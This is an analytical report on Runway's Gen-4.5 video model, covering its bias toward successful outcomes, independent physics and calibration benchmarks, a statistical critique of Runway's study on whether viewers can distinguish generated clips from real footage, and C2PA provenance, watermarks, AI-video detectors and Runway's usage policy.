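A real kick aimed hard and low at the grass beside a goal should almost never score. Even if 5% of such kicks did, 20 kicks would produce one goal on average, and four or more less than 2% of the time. The eleven goals here are strong evidence of success bias in this scene.

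The difference between the two rows also shows whether the aim has any effect. Here it is 35 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 7 to 57. The aim probably matters, but much less than it should, since in reality the difference would be around 90 points. A model with no bias toward success could also score badly on this measure, for example if it showed nearly every kick missing, whether well or badly aimed.

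The 11 wrong goals may have two different causes, and the first few frames after the kick help to separate them. If the ball sets off towards the grass and then curves into the goal, the clip breaks the laws of motion. If it sets off straight at the goal, the model did not follow the direction in the prompt, which could be ordinary poor adherence. A third batch of 20 clips, with the goal edited out of the picture, would cost another $12 and help to show whether the model can follow the direction. If the ball then goes to the right nearly every time, it can, and the presence of a goal changes the result.

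The test covers one scene and one wording. A basketball shot or a poured drink could give a quite different figure.

### Independent tests of Gen-4.5

Three studies from August and September 2026 tested Gen-4.5 itself. None directly measured success bias, but together they cover falling objects, chance events and multi-step tasks.

*Foresight at the Event Boundary* (Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on weight. The researchers filmed 62 real falls of a ball, a cube and a spinning top, and stopped each recording at release or impact. Six models then continued the scene from a prompt that didn't reveal the outcome. The researchers annotated 96 clips per model by hand, half starting at release and half at impact. The table gives the results for the release clips.

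| Measure | Real falls | Gen-4.5 | Veo 3.1 | Cosmos3-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips in which the object was let go | | 95.8% | 95.8% | 33.3% |
| Median wait before release | | 1.73 s | 0.94 s | 0.23 s |
| Median time from release to impact | 0.20 s | 0.25 s | 0.21 s | 0.29 s |
| Median time from impact to rest | 1.12 s | 2.29 s | 2.25 s | 0.25 s |
| Falls of plausible length | | 30% | 27% | 46% |
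| Falls without sideways drift | | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| Average acceleration, in m/s² | 9.81 | 5.35 | 4.47 | 8.09 |

Gen-4.5 nearly always produced the fall, and in 93.8% of the clips the object also landed. But the fall usually started late, with only 22.9% of the clips showing the release within the first second. The timing comparison may be partly unfair to Gen-4.5, which received a single frame, while Cosmos3-Nano received the preceding half second of video. A still of a hand beside a ball doesn't show that the hand has just let go, although the prompt described the event.

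On average, objects fell a little too slowly. An object that lands after 0.20 seconds has fallen about 20 centimetres. Taking 0.25 seconds to fall the same distance, or six frames instead of five, implies an acceleration of about 6.3 m/s², under two thirds of the Earth's. But the acceleration varied widely. Its standard deviation for Gen-4.5 was 5.67, larger than the average, so some objects fell far too slowly and others much faster. The figure for sideways drift probably overstates the problem, because the tolerance was only 10 pixels, under 1% of the width of a 720p frame.

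In the clips that began at impact, the object kept moving in 85.4% of Gen-4.5's versions. In four of the 48, Gen-4.5 showed the object being released again after it had landed, which is an error of causal order. Veo 3.1 made this error in 17.

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the AI company Odyssey, tested whether outcomes in generated clips match the true odds. The team chose nine scenes with known odds, such as a die that should show each face one time in six, and generated 32 clips of each scene with every model. A vision-language model classified the outcomes, and it agreed with people on 93.8% of a sample of 162 videos. The error in the table is the share of outcomes that would have to change to match the true odds, so 0 is perfect.

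| Scene | Gen-4.5 clips with a readable result | Error | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person turning left or right | 32 of 32 | 0.03 | No |
| Ball at a fork | 29 of 32 | 0.12 | No |
| Ball through pegs, drawn | 28 of 32 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Ball through pegs, photographic | 18 of 32 | 0.37 | No |
| Six-sided die | 30 of 32 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Numbered lottery ball | 20 of 32 | 0.50 | Yes |
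| Roulette colour | 7 of 32 | 0.12 | No |
| Suit of a drawn card | 1 of 32 | Too few clips | |
| Double pendulum | 0 of 32 | | |

Errors in different rows aren't directly comparable, because 32 clips can't match the odds for 20 lottery numbers as closely as the odds for two directions. A "no" in the last column doesn't mean that Gen-4.5 has the odds right, since only large errors show up in a sample this small. The walker turned one way 17 times and the other way 15 times, so Gen-4.5 can produce a nearly even mixture when neither outcome is a success. This makes the kick test more informative, because a general inability to vary would be a less likely explanation for a run of goals. Gen-4.5's overall score was 0.48, where 0 is ideal. That was second-best of the six models, behind Seedance 2.0 at 0.39.

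The same study suggests that strong guidance contributes to repetitive outcomes. On the one model that allowed the change, weaker guidance made the outcomes more varied but left more clips unreadable. A developer who tunes a model for clean clips that follow the prompt may therefore also reduce the variety of what happens in them.

He and colleagues tested models on 27 kinds of task, such as untying a knot or finding a way through a maze. They ran half of their 810 examples, about 405 clips per model. An AI judge scored how far each clip got with the task and how well it followed the rules. The final score was the product of the two, so a clip scored low if it broke the rules or made no progress. Gen-4.5 scored 36.6 out of 100, fifth of nine video models, compared with 51.0 for Seedance 2.0. By type of task, Gen-4.5 scored 45.0 for handling objects, 34.8 for events that unfold over time and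 22.9 for puzzles.

Gen-4.5's score for handling objects gives some support to Runway's claim of physical accuracy. It beat two models that were already out, Sora 2 (40.8) and Veo 3.1 (42.5). But its lead over Veo 3.1 was 2.5 points, which could easily depend on the choice of tasks, and "unprecedented" seems too strong a word for it. Seedance 2.0, released later, scored 56.0.

None of the three studies scores liquids separately, so Runway's claim about liquids rests on its own samples. A general physics score is a poor substitute, because models with the same overall score can differ on liquids. In *PhyGround* (2026), where people rated videos one physical law at a time, Wan 2.2 and Veo 3.1 tied at 3.28 overall, but Wan was better with solid objects and Veo was much better with liquids. *PhyGround* tested eight models, none of them Runway's.

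*HumanScore*, a paper on human movement, didn't test Gen-4.5 either, but its method suggests what to look for in a clip of a person: extra limbs, a forearm that changes length between frames, joints that bend too far, body parts that pass through each other, and sudden jumps in speed. The best of the 13 models it tested scored 92.6, and real videos scored 96.2.

### GWM-1 and the use of Gen-4.5 as a simulator

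A filmmaker decides in advance how a scene ends. Success bias saves money when the script calls for a goal. If the script calls for a miss, the director can generate another clip or cut away before the ball arrives. If a door opens too early, the director only has to generate the clip again.

The user of a world model, by contrast, doesn't know the outcome and wants the model to predict it. Runway says directly beneath its list of faults that they matter particularly for its work on world models, which must represent the results of actions accurately.

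Runway intended Gen-4.5 for this work from the start. In its post of 1 December 2025, which ForkLog reproduces, the company called the model its new foundation for world modeling. Ten days later it introduced GWM-1, a world model built on Gen-4.5, with versions for explorable environments, talking characters and robotics. Runway proposed using the robotics version to produce extra training data and to test a robot's control program without the robot.

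GWM-1's frame-by-frame generation should remove one source of causal errors, since a frame can't depend on frames that don't exist yet. Other errors can remain. A model that has learned that kicks usually score can still predict a goal one frame at a time, and it can still lose track of a cup that is hidden from view. How much of Gen-4.5's success bias GWM-1 inherited is unknown, and none of the benchmarks above tested it.

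A biased simulator could teach a robot to choose the wrong action. In an invented example, a robot can pick up cups with a careful grasp that takes four seconds or a quick one that takes two. The quick grasp usually fails, but the simulator shows it succeeding most of the time.

| | Careful grasp | Quick grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per minute | 15 | 30 |
| Success rate in reality | 90% | 30% |
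| Cups lifted per minute in reality | 13.5 | 9 |
| Success rate in the simulator | 95% | 80% |
| Cups lifted per minute in the simulator | 14.3 | 24 |

A robot trained in this simulator would learn to choose the quick grasp, and in a real kitchen it would drop 21 cups a minute. More training in the same simulator would only strengthen the habit. An engineer who used the simulator to compare the safety of two control programs would also approve the worse one.

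The bias only does damage if it differs between actions. If the simulator overstated both success rates by the same proportion, the careful grasp would still come out ahead. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) therefore tests for this difference as well as optimism. It compares actions that succeeded with actions that failed from the same starting point, and calls a model "failure-insensitive" if its predictions don't distinguish them. A robotics team could apply the same check to GWM-1 by replaying its own recorded failures and counting how many the simulator predicts as successes.

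*StressDream* (2026) steers a world model towards failures that the tester describes in words, to test a control program against bad outcomes the model would rarely generate unprompted. This can expose a dangerous grasp before anyone tries it on a real robot. It can't show how often the grasp would fail, and it covers only the failures the tester thought to describe.

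## Whether viewers can tell its clips from real footage

Viewers often have to pause and rewatch a clip to find an error of cause, permanence or outcome, but most people watch only once or twice at normal speed. Runway tested how well people recognize Gen-4.5's output under those conditions. *The Turing Reel*, which Runway published on 22 January 2026, the same week it released image-to-video, reports as its headline result that over 90% of participants "could not reliably distinguish" generated clips from real ones. The underlying figures support a weaker conclusion, because participants did a little better than guessing and the 90% is mostly a result of how short the test was.

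### What Runway did and found

Runway recruited 1,043 people and showed each 20 five-second clips in random order, 10 real and 10 generated. Participants had up to 10 seconds with each clip, enough to see it twice, and then judged whether it was real or generated.

The real clips came from Filmpac, a stock footage library, and fell into five categories: faces, full-body human motion, animals, nature scenes and urban environments. To make the generated clips, Runway gave Gen-4.5 the first frame of each source video, with default settings. It generated each clip only once and used the result unedited. It then trimmed the real and generated clips to the same length and matched their resolution, so that viewers couldn't use either to tell them apart.

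| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all clips | 57.1% |
| Correct on real clips | 58.0% |
| Correct on generated clips | 56.1% |
| Correct on clips of people (faces, hands, actions) | 58% to 65% |
| Correct on animals and architecture | 45% to 47% |
| Participants with at least 15 of 20 right | 99 (9.5%) |

The average participant judged 11.4 of 20 clips correctly, while random guessing would average 10. According to TechRadar's *Most people now can't separate AI videos from reality*, Runway's co-founder Anastasis Germanidis admitted to failing "quite a bit" himself. He suggested that clips of people were easier to judge because viewers most readily notice anything uncanny in them.

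### Where the 90% comes from

Runway counted a participant as able to tell the difference only if he or she got at least 15 clips right. It chose 15 because someone who guesses will reach that score less than 5% of the time. (A score of 14 would not do, since guessing produces 14 or more 5.8% of the time.) The chance of reaching 15 is a binomial sum:

$$P(X \ge 15) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

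Here $X$ is the number of clips a person gets right, $p$ is the chance of being right on any one clip, and $\binom{20}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick which $k$ of the 20 are the right ones. For pure guessing, $p$ is 0.5 and every sequence of answers is equally likely, so it is enough to count them:

$$\frac{15{,}504 + 4{,}845 + 1{,}140 + 190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 2.1\%$$

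If all 1,043 people had guessed, about 22 of them would have passed. Now suppose instead that everyone had exactly the same small skill, a 57.1% chance on each clip. The six terms become

$$0.0504 + 0.0210 + 0.0066 + 0.0015 + 0.0002 + 0.00001 \approx 8.0\%$$

which is about 83 people. In this imaginary group nobody is better than anybody else, and everyone is better than chance, yet Runway's method would report that 92% could not reliably tell the difference.

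The actual count was 99, which is 16 more than 83. Luck alone would move the count by up to about 17 in either direction in 95% of such tests, so the gap could be chance. If it isn't, a modest spread in ability is enough to explain it. The expected number of passes is 99 if individual accuracies vary around 57.1% with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The study gives no reason to believe that a separate 9.5% of viewers are skilled and everyone else is guessing.

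The published totals show that the 944 people described in the headline as those who "could not reliably distinguish" the clips did slightly better than chance as a group. Even if the other 99 had all scored a perfect 20, the 944 would still have averaged 10.5, or 52.6%. More plausibly, the 99 averaged around 15.5, which leaves the 944 at about 11.0, or 55%.

A short test with a strict threshold also fails people who are quite good. Someone who is right 70% of the time will score 15 or more in only 42% of 20-clip tests. A longer test would change the headline without any change in the viewers:

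| Clips in the test | Score needed to rule out guessing | Share of guessers who pass | Share who pass with 57.1% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 8% |
| 100 | 59 | 4.4% | 39% |
| 500 | 269 | 4.9% | 94% |

A 500-clip survey would be impractical, but the table shows that the "over 90%" figure depends on the length of the test. Unlike the 57.1%, it can't be compared with a figure from a test of another length.

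The result is also clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. The participants made 20,860 judgements, and with that many, guessing would give a result within 0.7 points of 50% in 95% of cases. The actual result is about 20 standard errors away. That somewhat overstates the certainty, because judgements by the same person or about the same clip aren't independent, but even a tenth as many independent judgements would put the result more than six standard errors from chance. Still, seven extra correct answers per hundred is not much use to someone deciding whether to believe a particular video.

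### How the design affects the result

Each generated clip started from a real frame, so the face, lighting and composition came from a camera and viewers had to judge mainly the motion. This is a sensible control, because people might otherwise have spotted the generated clips by their subject matter. But it limits the result to image-to-video. Runway did not test clips made from text, for which Gen-4.5 also has to get the appearance right.

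The clips were also only five seconds long, half of what the model can produce, and some of its typical faults take time to appear, such as an object that goes behind something and fails to come back. The five categories don't require such events either. Runway chose the categories and picked examples "representative of content people often aim to generate". Clips of doors, kicks and spilled drinks would have been just as fair a comparison with real footage and probably harder for the model.

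Runway put itself at a disadvantage by using the first clips the model generated. Someone who wants to deceive people, or just wants a good shot, can generate several versions and keep the most convincing. Runway's 56.1% is therefore probably higher than the figure would be for clips chosen by a careful user.

The page gives two different accounts of what participants saw. According to its introduction, Runway showed people "two videos from the same frame - one real, one generated". The method describes single clips, each judged separately. The results fit only the method, because they cover a total of 20 clips and give separate accuracy for real and generated ones. Judging a pair is a different task, because a viewer with two clips side by side knows that exactly one is generated and can compare them.

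Signal detection theory, the standard way of analysing such judgements, gives an estimate of how much that would help. It assumes that each clip produces an impression of artificiality that varies randomly, and it measures how far the average impression from generated clips lies above the average from real ones:

$$d' = z(0.561) - z(0.420) \approx 0.36$$

The first share is how often people called generated clips generated, and the second is how often they called real clips generated. The function $z$ converts each share into a distance in standard deviations. A person choosing between two clips should then be right with probability

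$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.25) \approx 0.60$$

where $\Phi$ converts back to a share. So Runway's participants would probably have picked the generated clip from a pair about 60% of the time, and perhaps more often, since two clips with the same opening frame make any difference in movement easier to see. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers who chose between two clips identified the synthetic one reliably, and did best when they could use what they saw. That experiment used other material, so it can't supply a number for Gen-4.5. A reader who takes Runway's introduction literally will still come away with too low an opinion of viewers.

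Runway sells generated video and released the study with a product, so it has an obvious interest in reporting that its clips are "indistinguishable from real video". To its credit, it published the number of participants, the threshold, the statistical test and the 57.1% figure, so outsiders can see that the headline is too strong. It didn't publish the number of source videos, the prompts that accompanied the first frames, or where it found what it calls a random sample of participants. It also didn't publish the individual answers, which would settle most of the questions here.

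Participants had similar scores on real and generated clips, which shows only that they didn't favour one answer over the other. Runway takes this as a sign that they had "no systematic detection strategy", but that doesn't follow, because someone who identified every clip correctly would also have similar scores, 100% on each kind.

### Animals and architecture

The most striking result is the 45% to 47% for animals and architecture, because guessing would do better. Runway concludes that generated clips in some categories are "more convincing than reality". It also writes that participants were more likely to take a generated clip for real than the other way round. These are two separate claims, and below-chance accuracy supports only the first. Here are two invented groups of viewers who both score 46%, with equal numbers of real and generated clips:

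| | Trusting viewers | Suspicious viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Generated clips they call generated | 36% | 56% |
| Real clips they call real | 56% | 36% |
| Accuracy | 46% | 46% |
| Generated clips they take for real | 64% | 44% |
| Real clips they take for generated | 44% | 64% |

In both columns, viewers call generated clips real more often than they call real clips real (64% against 56%, and 44% against 36%), which must happen whenever accuracy falls below 50%. But only the trusting viewers were fooled by most of the generated clips. The suspicious viewers recognized most of those clips but also mistook most of the real ones for generated. Runway hasn't published separate figures for real and generated clips in these categories, so nobody outside the company can tell which column is closer to what happened.

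Participants may have been suspicious of real footage because they knew that some of the clips were generated, and because professional stock footage of a building or a landscape can look too smooth and too well lit to be true. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), people recognized real footage of natural environments only about 48% of the time. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) compared 100 people who had first watched either generated or ordinary videos, and found that realistic AI videos reduce confidence in authentic ones.

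The number of clips also matters. If viewers saw four architecture clips and judged three with 55% accuracy, but only 20% judged the fourth correctly because it was real footage that looked artificial, the category's accuracy would be 46%. Even a thousand viewers wouldn't correct for this, because they would all be judging the same unusual clip.

The ranking of categories is the least dependable part of the study. Runway sampled five categories but reports no result for nature scenes. If all five had equal weight, with the two human categories at 58% and 65% and the two lowest at 45% and 47%, nature would need about 70% to bring the average up to 57.1%, which would make it the easiest category to judge. Otherwise, clips of people must have made up more than half of the test.

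### The same model in an independent test

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine generators, including Gen-4.5. They collected 1,830 real clips of storms, wars, accidents, political meetings and similar events. Like Runway, they gave the generators the first frame of each clip as the starting image, along with a detailed prompt describing what happened in the clip. Twenty students then labelled the silent clips as real, generated or uncertain, with three students judging each clip.

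For 1,803 clips from Gen-4.5, 59.7% of the judgements were correct ("generated"), 34.8% were "real" and 5.6% were "uncertain". For real footage, 71.9% were correct ("real") and 22.8% were "generated". The simple average of the two correct rates is 65.8%, nearly nine points above Runway's result.

Several things gave these students an advantage. They had no time limit, could replay a clip, and could open a sheet of 16 still frames from it. Each judged more than 2,600 videos. Up to ten clips shared each opening frame, and each clip went to three of the 20 students, so some students must have seen the same opening with different continuations. Length may also have been a clue, since the real clips ran for up to 15 seconds and averaged 10, while those from Gen-4.5 lasted 2 to 8. About nine in ten videos in the whole set were generated, so anyone who answered "generated" by habit would usually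 have been right. The group's 71.9% accuracy on real footage shows that the students as a whole didn't do this, but individual accuracy on generated clips ranged from 18.8% to 87.5%.

The comparison between generators is more reliable than the absolute figures, because the same people judged all of them under the same conditions. Leaving out any one student didn't change their ranking of the generators.

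| Generator | Judged generated | Judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 51.9% |
| Kling 3.0 | 45.1% | 47.7% |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 55.9% | 37.2% |
| Gen-4.5 | 59.7% | 34.8% |
| Hailuo 2.3 Fast | 63.0% | 31.8% |
| Four open-source settings, average | 68.6% | 26.3% |

Gen-4.5's clips were the fourth hardest to recognize as generated. The students mistook clips from Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 for real footage more often than they identified them as generated, which was not the case for Gen-4.5. Both models had also passed Gen-4.5 in the preference rankings.

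Some clips were much more convincing than the averages suggest. All three students judged the same 122 Gen-4.5 clips to be real, compared with about 76 expected from independent judgements at the average rate. Two more reviewers then looked at those 122 and agreed that 74 were real, so about one Gen-4.5 clip in 24 convinced all five people. At Runway's developer price, 24 five-second attempts cost $14.40, so someone willing to discard the failures doesn't need a large budget to get such a clip.

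### Other models, longer clips and clips from text

No independent study has repeated Runway's test on Gen-4.5 with a large sample of the public. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in design. In November 2025, the researchers showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. They picked generated clips that looked realistic and matched each with real footage of the same topic. Participants could watch each clip loop for as long as they wanted, and they correctly judged whether clips were real or generated 62.5% of the time.

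The table sets the main results side by side. The last column is the simple average of the two before it.

| Study | Generated clips | Right on generated | Right on real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Gen-4.5 from real first frames, 5 seconds | 56.1% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| Liang and colleagues | Gen-4.5 from real first frames, 2 to 8 seconds | 59.7% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney | 61.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
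| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3 from text, 8 to 12 seconds | 43% | 64% | 54% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Seven models, people speaking, 5 seconds | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64.3% |

All five averages fall between 54% and 66%, even though the models, subjects and viewers differed. Runway's figure is towards the low end but isn't an outlier, and its ten-second limit would help explain why it is lower than most.

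Sarfraz and colleagues provide the best evidence on text-to-video and on longer clips. They had 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production judge 36 silent clips, with unlimited replays. People identified only 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had made from text, but 79% of those that another model, LTX Video, had made from images. The difference doesn't establish that text gives more convincing results than images, because the two methods used different models and there were only six clips of each. The designers also generated several candidates and kept the best. Still, the result shows that clips as long as 8 to 12 seconds, made from text without a real starting image, can fool people, at least after someone has selected them.

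(Sarfraz and colleagues also report a general bias toward assuming that clips are synthetic. Their own totals point slightly the other way, with viewers taking about 43% of the AI clips for real and 36% of the real ones for AI. The bias is clear only for nature scenes.)

The last row of the table bears on Runway's finding that generated clips are easiest to detect when they show people. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, which seven recent models had generated from text or from a real first frame. Viewers recognized 52.6% of them as generated, close to chance. The same study found rates of 74.5% and 69.8% for two older collections, which contain more face swaps and altered lip movements than fully generated scenes. How easily viewers detect generated people may therefore depend on what the people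 are doing, because a full-body action gives the model more movement to get wrong than a seated speaker does.

Shykula and colleagues also report the breakdown missing from Runway's categories. Their viewers mistook 47.4% of the generated clips for real but only 24.0% of the real clips for generated, so in this study viewers did err more towards judging clips real.

### Skilled and trained viewers

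Xue and colleagues divided their participants into four groups by score. The top group averaged 82% and the bottom one 45%, but much of that gap is luck. If everyone had the same 62.5% chance of judging each of the 18 clips correctly, the best-scoring quarter would still average about 77% and the worst about 48%. The overall spread of scores does imply some real variation in skill, with a standard deviation of roughly 8 percentage points in underlying accuracy. That is about twice the spread that Runway's 99 high scorers would suggest, and it means that a viewer with a true accuracy of 75% or more is uncommon but not extremely rare.

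People are poor judges of whether they belong to that group. The lowest scorers expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the highest expected 64% and got 82%. Participants who rated their AI literacy highly performed better, but they also overestimated themselves by more. So a viewer's confidence that a clip is real is weak evidence that it is.

Experience with a particular kind of video seems to help more. In *Video Reality Test* (2025), human experts were right 81.25% of the time on ASMR clips, which show close-up actions such as cutting and tapping that viewers watch for the sensation. Even a small flaw in touch, sound or texture spoils the effect, which helps an attentive viewer. Short training has worked on still images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), US government analysts got better at telling generated images from real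 ones after a 30-minute lesson in 2024, in which an expert showed them the telltale patterns in 50 generated images and seven real ones. The researchers note that earlier visual training had improved people's detection of fakes without helping them recognize real images, so a course can easily make people more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart. Nobody has published a comparable trial with Gen-4.5's clips, and the patterns taught in 2024 may be out of date.

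### From the test to ordinary viewing

All of these studies told people to look for generated clips. *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes* reports an eye-tracking experiment with 40 people in which that instruction changed how they watched. Someone scrolling through a feed gets no such instruction and will probably notice less.

A feed also has a different mix of real and generated clips from Runway's test, in which half were generated. If one clip in ten in a feed were generated and people judged as they did in the test, then out of 1,000 clips they would flag 56 of the 100 generated ones and 378 of the 900 real ones. Only 13% of the flagged clips would be generated. With the higher accuracy that Liang and colleagues measured for Gen-4.5, that share would rise to 23%.

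## Establishing where a clip came from and limiting misuse

Viewers are only slightly better than chance at telling Gen-4.5's clips from real footage, so finding out where a clip came from takes evidence beyond how it looks. The best evidence is a record that the generating service attached to the file. Without one, the remaining options are to check for a hidden watermark, run software that estimates whether AI made the clip, and research who posted it first.

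Runway says that all its outputs include C2PA metadata, a signed record of origin, and adds that the standard is "not infallible". The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the standard, and many companies call the record Content Credentials.

### How the record works

A service that follows the standard creates the record when it saves the clip. The record begins with statements, which the standard calls assertions. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes two kinds that matter for generated video, one that lists the actions that created or changed the file and one that discloses the use of AI. If AI altered only part of a picture, the record can also mark that part.

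The service then ties the statements to the video by adding a hash to the record. A hash is a fixed-length number that a standard formula derives from the video data. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different number.

Finally, the service signs the record with a private key, a number that only the service holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but they can't use that key to forge one. The public key comes in a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms which company the key belongs to. Secure websites prove their identity in much the same way.

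To verify a clip, a program recalculates the hash, tests the signature with the public key, and checks who issued the certificate. If all three checks pass, the named company signed these statements about this exact file, and nobody has changed either since. The statements could still be false or misleading, as Google Cloud's *Content Credentials* warns. For example, someone could play a Gen-4.5 clip on a good monitor and film it with a camera that signs its recordings, and the new file would have a valid record from a real camera.

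### Checking a clip

The free Verify tool reads these records from an uploaded file or a web address. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the Verify tool* lists MP4, MOV and PNG among the accepted formats, which should cover everything Gen-4.5 exports, since ProRes video normally comes in a MOV file. Google's Gemini app can also read the records, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. With either tool, the file should be the earliest copy available, because a screen recording is a new video and doesn't contain the original's record.

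| Result | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Valid record that names Runway and Gen-4.5 | Strong evidence that Gen-4.5 made the clip |
| Valid record that names Runway but not the model | The clip came through Runway, but another model may have made or edited it |
| Valid record from a camera | The camera recorded the picture, possibly from a screen |
| Record that fails the check | The file changed after signing, perhaps only because someone trimmed it |
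| No record | Very little |

The second row matters because Gen-4.5 is one of many models on Runway's service. For example, a record from the editing model Aleph can belong to a real recording in which AI changed one object. Conversely, a Gen-4.5 clip made in Adobe Firefly may carry Adobe's signature.

A clip can fail the check without any bad intent. Google Cloud explains that any change made with software that doesn't support the standard counts as tampering, which would include adjusting the colours in an older program.

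### What a missing record shows

Real footage usually has no provenance record, and a Gen-4.5 clip can lose its record before it reaches the viewer. The more often that happens, the weaker a missing record is as evidence that a clip didn't come from Gen-4.5.

Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 20% chance that Gen-4.5 made a clip and a check finds no record. If 90% of Gen-4.5 clips lose their record on the platform where it appeared, the chance falls only to

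$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 18\%$$

If the clip came directly from the person who made it, and only 10% of clips sent that way lose their record, the chance falls to about 2%. Both loss rates are invented, and the second calculation assumes that nobody removed the record on purpose, which someone who wants to deceive a journalist has good reason to do.

Social platforms usually re-encode uploads, which creates a new file. OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that editing, converting or sharing a file can remove its metadata. FAXTR's *How to Tell If a Video Was Made With Runway*, a guide from a fact-checking service, claims that platforms strip the metadata whenever they re-encode an upload. It gives no figures for individual platforms, so its claim is only a rule of thumb.

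A newsroom that often deals with one platform can test whether that platform removes provenance records from clips. It can upload several Gen-4.5 clips with valid records, check whether the platform shows viewers a label, then download the clips and run them through Verify. It should repeat the test occasionally because platforms change how they process video.

### Whether Runway also uses a watermark

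A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself, so it can survive some changes that remove metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* recommends using both watermarks and metadata, and OpenAI checks images for C2PA records and for SynthID, a watermark that Google also uses.

It is unclear whether Runway watermarks its videos as well as attaching a C2PA record. In *Foundations for Safe Generative Media*, published on Runway's site, Ghadiyaram (2024) wrote that the company adds "invisible watermarks to every Runway generation" and thereby keeps evidence "in the metadata". Watermarks and metadata are different methods, so Runway may use both, or "watermark" may be a loose description of the C2PA record. FAXTR takes it to mean a real watermark but notes that there is no public tool for reading one.

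For now, a watermark is of little use to an outsider trying to tell whether a clip came from Gen-4.5. Google's watermark check doesn't help, because it identifies only content that Google's own models made or edited.

### Automatic detectors

A detector is a network trained on examples to score how likely it is that AI made a given video. It needs no record or watermark, but it can only look for the traces it learned, and a new generator may leave different ones.

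In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 33 detectors on videos from 31 generators. They first converted every video to the same compression format, because a detector could otherwise score well by learning that the real and generated videos came in different formats.

The measure is the chance that a detector gives a random generated video a higher score than a random real one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. The generated videos in the default training set all came from Open-Sora. The table shows how four of the detectors did on videos from Open-Sora and from other generators.

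| Detector | Open-Sora | Wan 2.1 | Average of 20 open-source test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| X3D | 100% | 63.6% | 84.1% |
| UniFormerV2 | 100% | 76.4% | 83.3% |
| NPR | 100% | 48.1% | 68.8% |
| MViTv2 | 100% | 48.7% | 66.2% |

All four detectors were perfect on videos from the generator they were trained on, but two of them did no better than guessing on videos from Wan 2.1. A seller's claim of 99% accuracy therefore means little unless the seller names the generators in the test.

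Ma and colleagues' study covered 31 systems, 11 of them commercial or otherwise closed, but it did not include Gen-4.5, Veo 3 or Sora 2. The only Runway models in it were the much older Gen-2 and Gen-3. The results are good evidence that detectors can fail on unfamiliar generators, but they don't show how accurate detectors are on Gen-4.5 clips.

A buyer can roughly estimate a detector's detection rate with fifty five-second Gen-4.5 clips, which cost $30 on Runway's developer interface. The buyer should run the clips through the platform where the detector will be used before testing them, since compression may hide the traces the detector relies on. If the detector catches 45 of the 50, its true detection rate for clips of that kind is probably between 79% and 96%.

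The test needs many more real clips than generated ones. A detector that flags none of 50 real clips could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 7%, while one that flags none of 500 could have a rate of up to about 0.8%. The difference matters because most clips that people check are real.

#### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 90% of generated clips and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. It checks 10,000 clips, 200 of which are generated.

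| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Real | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are right, or about 27%. In general, if $s$ is the share of generated clips the detector catches, $f$ the share of real clips it wrongly flags and $b$ the share of all clips that are generated, the share of correct alarms is

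$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.27$$

Catching more fakes barely makes a detector's alarms more reliable. With a 5% false alarm rate, even a detector that caught every generated clip would be right in only 29% of its alarms. To be right in 90% of them while still catching 90% of the fakes, it would have to cut its false alarm rate to 0.2%.

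The same detector is much more useful on clips that are already suspect. If half the clips sent to a fact-checking desk are generated, about 95% of the clips it flags will be generated. A platform could sensibly use it to choose clips for human review, but automatically deleting the clips it flags would remove far more real footage than fake.

### What Runway forbids and how it enforces the rules

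Runway's *Usage Policy*, last updated on 6 March 2026, forbids using another person's image, video or voice without permission. It also bans impersonation, fraud, deliberate deception, nudity, graphic violence, the promotion of terrorism, harassment, and attempts to copy the style of a known living artist. The rules are stricter when a clip depicts a child. Runway reports any child sexual abuse material it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organization that works with law enforcement.

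Automated systems and Runway staff screen the prompts and images that users submit and what the models generate. Runway can suspend an account for any violation, and the user can appeal by email.

The only accuracy figures for this screening are from October 2024, more than a year before Gen-4.5. Ghadiyaram compared Runway's visual moderation system with the best outside service the company had tested:

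| | Runway's system | Best outside service |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught (recall) | 88% | 79% |
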